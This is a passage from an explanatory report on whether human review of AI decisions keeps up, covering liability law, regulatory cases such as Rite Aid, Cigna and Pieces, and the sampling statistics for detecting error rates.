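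Deployers can count as manufacturers. The definition quoted by DataGuidance, a regulatory research service, includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a hospital that builds its own tool for reading scans is that tool's manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

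Product safety rules may define a substantial modification. If they set no threshold, the European Union's directive applies a two-part test. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. A hospital that buys a tool designed for adults' scans and retrains it to read children's has changed the tool's purpose and probably added a hazard, so it would be liable as the tool's manufacturer. Adjusting a sensitivity setting within the range the manufacturer planned for would not have this effect. A system that keeps learning in use can substantially modify itself, and the same principles then apply, according to DataGuidance.

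Under the directive, the injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, according to the legal publisher Chambers. But if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective, whereas English judges may choose whether to draw inferences from missing records. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, and such requirements could include those in the AI Act. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

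The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. It therefore does not help someone whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad American statute on AI decisions in 2024, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and in May the governor signed a replacement. The new statute mainly requires deployers to tell people what happened, whereas the old one would have made them take steps to prevent discrimination by their systems.

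The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it. The law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. A deployer has to tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days. It must also keep records for three years.

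A person who gets an adverse decision can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the statute defines better than most statutes do. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and be trained to review it. They must also look at the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not simply default to that output. But the deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the attorney general still has to write rules on how it will work.

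A lender with the insurer's volume, error rate and ten reviewers could handle 600 review requests a week if a proper review of the evidence took 30 minutes instead of six. If half of the 20 people wrongly refused each week asked for a review, and total requests stayed under 600, the reviewers would see ten serious errors. Random checks would show them 0.3. Review on request is a far better use of their time because the people affected have already picked out the suspicious cases. It doesn't help the other ten people, who may not have known that anything was wrong.

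The insurer itself would probably avoid the statute's requirements. The statute counts claims decisions as part of insurance, but it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to an existing Colorado law on unfair discrimination by algorithms. It also excludes fraud prevention, so a customer locked out of her account by a bank's fraud software could not use the statute to demand a review. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, and until 2030 he must normally give a deployer 60 days to fix a curable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated.

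California's AB 316 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and bars them from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under a similar provision in Colorado, using an automated system excuses nobody from existing obligations. AB 316 does not create a duty to monitor, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. The law's practical effect may be modest, since courts seemed unlikely to accept the autonomy defence anyway, but it removes an argument that a deployer might have used to prolong a case.

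### Rite Aid and the missing tests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has shown how a regulator can act without an AI statute. It can stop unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the benefits. In December 2023 it used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had run facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The software compared shoppers with pictures of suspected shoplifters and sent alerts to staff, who followed people, searched them or told them to leave.

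The FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. It had flagged the same suspect at dozens of stores across the country, which should have told somebody that it was unreliable. The complaint is useful to other deployers because it lists what Rite Aid had failed to do:

- consider the risk of misidentifying people, including the higher risk for some racial groups
- test the system's accuracy before using it
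- keep poor-quality pictures out of the database
- train the staff who acted on alerts
- track how often the alerts were wrong

Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the FTC's list describes the legal minimum.

In these stores, an employee handled every alert, or nearly every one, before it could affect a customer, and the FTC still called the practice unfair. Staff had no good way to tell false matches from true ones, and nobody counted the false matches. The insurer is in a similar position if it knows how many claims its reviewers read but not how many refusals were wrong.

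### American banks

US banks used to have unusually specific guidance on checking their models. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, told them to review each model at least once a year, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no interval and says that how often a bank monitors a model should depend on the model and how much the bank relies on it. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it says that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

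A footnote in the bank regulators' guidance on models excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applications, but not an AI agent that reads the same applications and decides them. This looks backwards, because banks have had decades to learn how scoring models fail and very little time with agents. The regulators' caution has some basis, since they wrote the guidance for models that produce numerical estimates, and an agent that sends emails and moves money needs other controls. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

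Until regulators produce something more, a bank's general obligations still apply to its agents. Sullivan & Cromwell stress that the excluded systems remain subject to ordinary expectations about risk management and governance. Supervisors can act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. Credit law also requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific reasons, which a bank would struggle to do if it could not explain its agent's decision.

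Even where SR 26-2 applies, its main test, outcomes analysis, works poorly for refusals because it compares a model's outputs with what later happened. A bank can see which borrowers repaid, but it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have. The insurer has the same problem, because its records don't distinguish unpaid valid claims from unpaid invalid ones unless somebody complains or a reviewer reopens the claim.

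### The UK Consumer Duty

If the insurer sells to consumers in Britain, the most important rules for it come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. It applies equally whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

A firm must regularly monitor the outcomes its customers get. It must look for groups who do worse than others, deal with the cause, and report to its board at least once a year. The insurer could formally comply by reporting that 99.99% of its decisions contain no serious error, but that average wouldn't show whether most of the 20 weekly errors fell on one group, such as customers whose medical invoices were in a foreign language. To find out, the insurer would have to break down refusals, complaints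 and overturned decisions by type of customer, which needs no extra reviewers.

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act as a prudent firm would, so a single bad outcome does not prove a breach. A separate FCA rule forbids insurers to reject a claim unreasonably, and a wrongful refusal could break that rule even if the insurer's monitoring was good. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The FCA can also take action against the firm and, under separate rules, its senior managers.

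### Results, procedures and numbers

Some of these rules require a result. Others require a procedure, and a deployer that follows it can comply while the harm continues.

| Rule | Applies from | What it demands | How much people must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Procedure | Not stated |
| Product Liability Directive | Products from after 9 December 2026 | Result: a product without defects | Not stated |
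| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless delayed | Procedure | Adverse decisions, on request, where commercially reasonable |
| California AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | Neither: it removes a defence | Not stated |
| FTC rule on unfair practices | Already in force | Result, but the FTC looks closely at procedure | Not stated |
| SR 26-2 | 17 April 2026 | Procedure, not enforceable | Left to the bank |
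| UK Consumer Duty | July 2023 | Reasonable steps towards a result | Not stated |
| FCA rule on rejecting claims | Already in force | Result | Not stated |

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the clearest numerical requirement. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from a face or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Checking every such match is feasible only because the system should produce few that anyone needs to act on. Rules for particular trades can go further than general statutes. British surveyors have a rule on sampling AI outputs, and securities regulators require trading firms to set limits that apply before orders reach the market.

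Requiring every deployer to review the same percentage of decisions would be little better. At the insurer's 1.5%, a small lender that makes 2,000 decisions a week would review only 30. If its error rate were the same as the insurer's, it would find an error about every six years, compared with every three weeks for the insurer. A better rule would require each deployer to state the smallest error rate its checks could detect and how long that would take. None of the general rules in the table requires this. The insurer can truthfully tell any regulator that its staff complete 3,000 reviews a week, but after a month it will still not know whether it wrongly refuses 20 people a week or 40.

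## Measuring whether human review keeps up

The insurer can use its existing staff to measure, within a few weeks, how many errors its reviewers notice and whether they can act on them.

The research literature offers organisations little guidance on measuring whether human review keeps up. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers keep recommending human oversight without specifying who reviews, what evidence they use, or what authority they have to overrule the system.

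### Counting and timing

Measurement starts with counting the outputs by type and by what happens when one is wrong. At the insurer, all 20 of the week's serious errors are refusals. Suppose, for this calculation only, that the AI refuses one claim in ten, or 20,000 a week. Ten reviewers who read only refusals would cover 15% of them and come across three serious errors a week instead of 0.3. This costs nothing extra, but the insurer would then need some other check on overpayments.

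A real insurer would have to measure how long an adequate review takes instead of assuming six minutes. It could give experienced claims handlers a batch of old claims whose correct outcome it knows, with all the original documents and no target to meet, and record how long they take to get the answer right. The average depends on the mix of claims. If one claim in ten involves a foreign hospital and takes 30 minutes, the average rises to 8.4 minutes and the ten reviewers get through about 2,140 claims a week instead of 3,000. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, argues that teams systematically underestimate checking time because AI produces the work so quickly. He has no field data, but it is an easy mistake to make.

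Capacity and coverage follow by arithmetic.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Time for each claim | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random spot checks | 10 | 6 minutes | 1.5% of claims |
| Proper review of every claim | 667 | 6 minutes | 100% of claims |
| Ten people sign off every claim | 10 | 5.4 seconds | 100% of claims, on paper |
| Spot checks on refusals only | 10 | 6 minutes | 15% of refusals |
| Proper review of every refusal | 67 | 6 minutes | 100% of refusals |

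The last two rows depend on the assumption that the AI refuses one claim in ten. The middle row is the dangerous one, because the insurer could truthfully report that a person had approved every decision.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has been accused of something close to that middle row. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared each treatment with the patient's diagnosis and sent the mismatches to company doctors, who signed the refusals in batches. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with 30,000 hours at the six minutes each used in the worked case.

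Cigna disputes this account. In its public reply, it describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI. It says it applies the system to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically, and lets the patient's doctor resubmit a refused claim with a different diagnosis code. The reply does not mention the 1.2-second figure, but Cigna called it inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document filed by both sides. There, Cigna also said that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a refusal.

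The time spent on each claim can be roughly estimated without the disputed average. According to the internal scorecard that ProPublica saw, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked 40 hours a week on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each. (Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about these numbers.) Ten seconds may be enough to confirm that two codes don't match, which the software has already done, but it is not enough to open a patient's file and exercise medical judgement. The dispute is therefore about which of these the doctor was supposed to do.

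No court has decided that yet. Patients sued in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let their claims for breach of fiduciary duty and under California's unfair competition law continue. According to Courthouse News, he thought a medical director who merely "pushes the button" would conflict with the plain language of the plan, but he was ruling only on whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Two of six named plaintiffs remain. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members. Under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), arguments about the class would run until March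 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To measure the detection gap, which coverage does not show, an organisation can put decisions it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' ordinary queue, without telling them which ones, and count how many they catch. Airports do this with software that projects pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

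The insurer could take 100 old claims that it wrongly refused and later paid, rebuild each one with the AI's refusal and reasons attached, and add 25 a week to the queue for four weeks. This would use less than 1% of the review time. Someone outside the review team has to keep the list of planted claims and make sure none leads to a real letter or payment.

Suppose the reviewers catch 60 of the 100. With a test of that size, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. At 60%, ten reviewers who read 1.5% of claims at random would catch 0.9% of the serious errors, or about one every five or six weeks. Even if the insurer hired all 667 reviewers and had them read every claim, they would miss eight of the 20 wrongful refusals each week.

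Even this result probably overstates how well the reviewers do. The insurer knows it got an old claim wrong only because somebody noticed, so the planted set should also include kinds of error that nobody has complained about. The test also makes errors far more common than they really are. Someone who reads 300 randomly chosen claims a week will see a genuine serious error about once every 33 weeks, but during the test one claim in every 120 is a plant. People are worse at finding things they rarely see. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for tools among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the insurer keeps planting errors permanently, its reviewers will find something in most weeks, which should help keep them alert.

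Many organisations instead report an override rate, which is how often reviewers change the system's decision. This is useful only alongside a known error rate. If 5% of a recruitment tool's rejections are wrong, and reviewers who read all the rejections overturn 0.5% of them, the reviewers are missing at least nine in ten of the mistakes. At the insurer, where one decision in 10,000 contains a serious error, the override rate would be close to zero whether reviewers were attentive or had stopped reading.

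Appeals are a poor substitute for either measure. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. According to a congressional committee chair's figures, cited in ProPublica's follow-up report, patients appealed about a fifth of refusals for a different Cigna product and won about 80% of those appeals. If PxDx appeals succeeded as often, they would show that 4% of its refusals were wrong, but not how many of the 95% that nobody appealed were also wrong.

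A reviewer who spots an error must also be able to act on it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call oversight nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The insurer can check for this by having someone sit with a reviewer for a morning and note whether she sees the hospital's invoice or only the AI's summary of it, whether she can pay the claim herself or needs a manager's approval, and whether reversing a decision puts her behind on her target. (Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.) The insurer can also trace the last 20 overrides to see in how many the customer was paid.

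### Automation bias

Reviewers miss errors partly because the machine has already given them an answer. In experiments, this automation bias affects experts as well as novices. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

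People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The study was small, and because every doctor had the training, it can't show how much the training helped. Showing people the system's reasons doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Kasneci and Kasneci cite several studies in which explanations did not bring people's trust into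 line with the system's accuracy.

Other experiments are more encouraging, at least for tasks that people do better than AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But the result depended on which was better to begin with, as people who are good at a task seem to know when to ignore the AI. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

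This is a problem for the insurer because its AI seldom makes a serious error. Suppose 667 reviewers read everything and wrongly overturned one correct decision in 1,000. They would make about 200 new mistakes a week while correcting at most 20. Some of those mistakes would merely be payments to people who weren't entitled to them, but others would be wrongful refusals. Checking each override before it takes effect would prevent many of these mistakes.

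It seems to help if people decide before they see the AI's answer. Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses that doctors and language models had made separately on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups beat doctors or models alone. The insurer could copy this by hiding the AI's decision until the reviewer has recorded her own. If that raised the time for each claim from six minutes to ten, the team would review 1,800 claims a week instead of 3,000, and the detection rate would have to rise from 60% to 100% to make up for the loss.

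### Software companies

Software companies ran into the capacity problem early and keep good records of it. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which colleagues traditionally review before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

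The company reached its target. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers' main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, at 1.46-fold. Because the number of developers also grew, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
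|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The company apparently could not increase the amount of careful review. If the 89% figure also applies to early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

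He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as reverts, also stayed about level. These figures don't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. The steady revert rate is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers quickly undo code that stops a product from working. But they revert a change only when they notice a fault and choose not to patch it. Reverts therefore miss security holes that nobody has found, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain in two years. A steady share of a growing total also means more reverts, and the number per developer rose by about 1.4 times. The merge rate is weaker evidence still, because lenient reviewing raises it.

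There is evidence on the other side, some of it from the same company. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments than those written by people. But *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. The findings may differ because of who submits the work. In the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points below the 80%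 rate for others, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The review rate was below 30% among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and uses them in its own work, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent took one action an hour that needed a six-minute check, 3,000 people would have to be checking at any moment.

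### When review has become a formality

Review usually decays gradually, and no single figure proves that it has. These signs should worry a manager:

- reviewers finish faster than the timed minimum, or approve in batches
- they miss most of the planted errors
- volume grows, the number of reviewers doesn't, and the backlog stays short
- approvals rise while written comments don't
- reviewers see the system's summary but not the evidence behind it
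- the organisation scores them on speed alone
- nobody can remember the last time a reviewer's objection changed anything

The short backlog is the easiest to misread, since it looks like efficiency.

An organisation in this position can let the AI do less. If the insurer required its ten reviewers to properly approve every claim, the AI could decide only 3,000 a week, and the insurer would lose nearly all of the benefit. But it can require approval for just a small class of decisions. If 200 claims a week exceed £50,000, approving each one beforehand takes 20 of the reviewers' 300 available hours.

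The insurer can also keep the volume and choose better what people read. In Sweden's MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women, software scored each mammogram and sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Standard practice was two for every mammogram. The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings, against 1.76 under standard practice, so the lighter reading does not seem to have let more cancers through. The trial had no group screened by software alone, so it cannot show that the radiologists were still necessary. It also depended on a working risk score, which the insurer does not have yet. A score from the claims AI itself might well rate that AI's worst mistakes as safe, so the insurer should still choose some of what people read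 at random.

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. The company they studied had instead relied mostly on automated review. That may have been the right decision, but researchers have only begun to evaluate how well automated reviewers work.

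## What a sampling audit can and cannot detect

Planted errors test how well the reviewers catch mistakes in the claims they read. To learn about the 197,000 claims a week that nobody reads, the insurer has to draw conclusions from a random sample. Two short formulas give the chance that a sample contains a serious error and the strongest conclusion that a clean sample supports.

### The chance of finding anything

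Let p be the share of decisions that contain a serious error, and n the number of decisions in the sample. One randomly chosen decision is free of serious error with probability 1 − p. All n of them are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 1 − p multiplied by itself once for each decision. The chance that the sample contains at least one serious error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the insurer, p is 0.0001 and n is 3,000. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself 3,000 times gives about 0.74, so the chance that a week's sample contains at least one serious error is about 26%. In roughly three weeks out of four, even perfect reviewers would find no serious error because the sample contains none.

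Reviewers also miss some of the errors they read. If they recognise 70%, the optimistic end of the range estimated from the planted claims, p in the formula becomes 0.7 × p, and the chance of finding at least one error in a given week drops to 19%.

| Weeks of sampling | Chance that reviewers have found a serious error | Serious errors the AI has made by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 20 |
| 5 | 65% | 100 |
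| 10 | 88% | 200 |
| 14 | 95% | 280 |

The audit takes about five weeks on average to find its first serious error. By then the AI has made roughly 100 of them, and the insurer knows about one. Together these errors have cost customers £200,000.

### What a clean sample proves

If the reviewers find no errors in a sample of n, the insurer can still calculate the highest plausible error rate, p. Statisticians usually consider a clean sample implausible if its probability is below 5%, so the insurer solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

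In the 1990s, some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event never occurs in a sample larger than about 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. A surgeon whose first 100 patients all survive can therefore rule out a death rate above 3% at that confidence level, but not one of 2%.

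If the insurer's reviewers find no serious errors in a week of 3,000 reviews, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 in 1,000, or 200 serious errors a week, which is ten times the true number. If the reviewers recognise only 70% of errors, the limit rises to about 290. The result can't rule out 200 errors, but that doesn't mean 200 are likely. It is also consistent with 20 errors or none.

The limit would fall to 50 errors a week after four clean weeks and to 20 after ten. But if the AI makes 20 serious errors a week, even perfect reviewers have only a 5% chance of finding none in ten weeks. An organisation can therefore usually prove a given error rate with a clean sample only if the system's true error rate is well below it.

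A single error is also hard to interpret. Finding one in 3,000 claims suggests 67 a week, but the true number could plausibly be between 2 and 370. After a year, reviewers who recognised 70% of errors would have read 156,000 claims and found about 11 serious errors. The insurer could then estimate that the AI makes between 10 and 36 a week. It could tell the board that the problem is real, but not whether this year was better than last year.

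The rule of three is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism grows when people combine several limits. If the insurer sorts its claims into ten types of equal size and reviews 300 of each without finding an error, the limit for each type is 1%, or 200 errors a week. A manager who added the ten limits would report up to 2,000 errors a week, although the limit from all 3,000 clean reviews taken together is 200.

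Neither formula includes the total number of decisions, so the percentage reviewed is a poor guide to what a review can detect. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes a hypothetical insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while the share its staff review falls from 10% to 5%. The article presents this as a weaker check with the same paperwork. However, if the 10% applied to the 1,000 decisions and the 5% to the 5,000, the number of reviews rose from 100 to 250. A clean sample would then rule out an error rate above 1.2% instead of 3%, so the insurer would know more about how often its system fails. The system could still be harming more people, because 1.2% of 5,000 decisions is 60 errors a week, while 3% of 1,000 is 30.

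### An advertised rate of 1 in 100,000

Suppliers sometimes quote error rates far lower than any of these. Pieces Technologies (2023), whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment, announced that it had produced more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%. (A hallucination is a statement that the source material doesn't support.) The company said it was on track for less than one severe error in a million, and later advertised a rate below 1 in 100,000.

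The rule of three gives the number of clean reviews needed to support each of these figures. At six minutes a review, that number determines how long the insurer's ten reviewers would need.

| Claimed rate of severe errors | Clean reviews needed | Time for the insurer's whole team |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 weeks |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 19 years |

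One severe error among the 300,000 would raise the requirement to about 474,000. Six minutes is also optimistic for medical records. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes research in which a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label the errors in each AI-generated summary. At that speed, ten reviewers would need almost 30 years to check 300,000 summaries.

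Published research is much smaller in scale. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, describe what they believe is the largest manual evaluation of AI-written clinical notes. Fifty doctors checked 450 notes on simulated consultations, with two doctors reading each note and a senior clinician settling disagreements. They found 191 hallucinated sentences out of 12,999, 84 of which could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Even if all 450 notes had been clean, the study would have supported a rate no lower than 1 in 150 notes. A more recent hospital study, summarised in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), covered 384 discharges, and doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 of the summaries.

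In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces, whose product was in use at four or more major Texas hospitals. His office said its investigation had found that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law or misstating its error rate, and said the press release misrepresented the agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company paid no penalty. It agreed to explain its performance figures more clearly and to tell customers how to use its products and what harm the products could do.

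The settlement shows that a state can challenge an AI supplier's accuracy figures under ordinary consumer protection law. Because the parties settled, no court weighed the evidence, so the true error rate wasn't established and could have been below 1 in 100,000. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports how many summaries anyone had checked.

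Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, which was certainly enough to check. At the advertised rate, fewer than 54 of them would have contained a severe error. But the number generated doesn't show how many anyone checked. In the company's 2023 announcement, a hospital's chief medical officer cited how few edits clinicians had made. Like an override rate, the number of edits reflects only the errors somebody noticed.

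A buyer can test any such claim by dividing three by the advertised rate and asking whether the supplier has checked that many outputs. The buyer should also check the units. The 2023 announcement gave the rate once as "<.001" and once as less than 0.1%, which are equal. A rate of ".001%" would be a hundred times smaller.

### Errors that samples find easily

Sampling works well when errors are common. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, researchers had a language model check 213 prescriptions for problems. It gave false advice on 42 of them, or 19.7%, including wrong doses and invented drug interactions. When the researchers gave the model reference information about the drugs and reran the same prescriptions, it gave false advice on 10, or 4.7%. The sample was easily large enough to show that the change had worked, partly because both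 versions checked the same prescriptions. Only the first version went wrong on 33 of them, and only the second on one. The insurer's team could read 213 claims in a little over two hours.

A random sample can also reveal a sudden jump in the error rate if the jump is big enough, but it is hard to decide when to raise the alarm. The statistician Wheeler (2011) points out in *Working with Rare Events* that the count of a rare event is zero in most periods. If the insurer investigated every time the reviewers found a serious error, it would hold an investigation about every five weeks even when the error rate had not changed. It could instead investigate only when they find two or more serious errors in a week.

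| Serious errors a week | Average number found | Chance of two or more finds in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the usual level) | 0.21 | 2% |
| 40 | 0.42 | 7% |
| 200 | 2.1 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 21 | Almost 100% |

This rule would produce a false alarm about once a year, which seems tolerable. It would usually catch a tenfold jump in wrongful refusals within two weeks. If the AI began refusing valid claims at a hundred times the usual rate, the team would find the first one after about an hour and a half of reading, provided it was reading current claims rather than last week's. A doubling would go unnoticed for about 15 weeks on average, during which the AI would wrongly refuse 300 more people than usual.

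### Choosing where to look

The insurer can do much better by sampling where errors are likely, and the simplest clue is whether the AI refused the claim. If reviewers read only refusals, and the AI refuses one claim in ten as assumed earlier, the chance that a week's 3,000 reviews contain a serious error rises from 26% to about 95%. If they found none, the insurer could rule out more than 20 serious errors that week, instead of more than 200.

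A narrower clue helps even more. Suppose all 20 of the week's errors fall among 500 claims of one type, such as those with invoices from foreign hospitals. One claim in 25 of that type is then a serious error, and 75 reviews have about a 95% chance of including at least one. That is a day's work for one person. A random sample would need about 30,000 reviews for the same chance, or ten weeks of the whole team's time. (Both figures are for reviewers who recognise every error. At 70% they become roughly 106 and 43,000.)

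However, this saves reviews only if the insurer knows which type of claim to check. Otherwise it would have to sample every type. Its 200,000 claims would make 400 groups of 500, and reviewing 75 from each would take 30,000 reviews, the same as before.

Reviewers often have clues about where to look for errors, because errors tend to cluster. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, 9 of the 19 hallucinations that reviewers found were in the part of the summary about the patient's physical function. Nineteen is a small number, but a reviewer short of time would sensibly start there. Insurance Thought Leadership lists events that should lead an insurer to look harder, including a change of model or data, a new product, a run of complaints, a rise in overrides, and unexpected differences between groups of customers.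 An automated monitor can also pick cases for people to read.

The findings from a targeted sample apply only to the group it came from. If reviewers find 3 serious errors in 75 foreign invoices, the rate is 4%, and a manager who applied that rate to all 200,000 claims would wrongly report 8,000 serious errors a week. A targeted sample with no errors also gives no information about the 199,500 claims outside the group. This is a further reason to keep part of the sample random. If the insurer split the 3,000 reviews equally between random and targeted samples, finding no serious errors in the random half would rule out a weekly total above 400, whereas 3,000 random reviews would rule out a total above 200. That loss of precision is reasonable in exchange for a good chance of finding a cluster.

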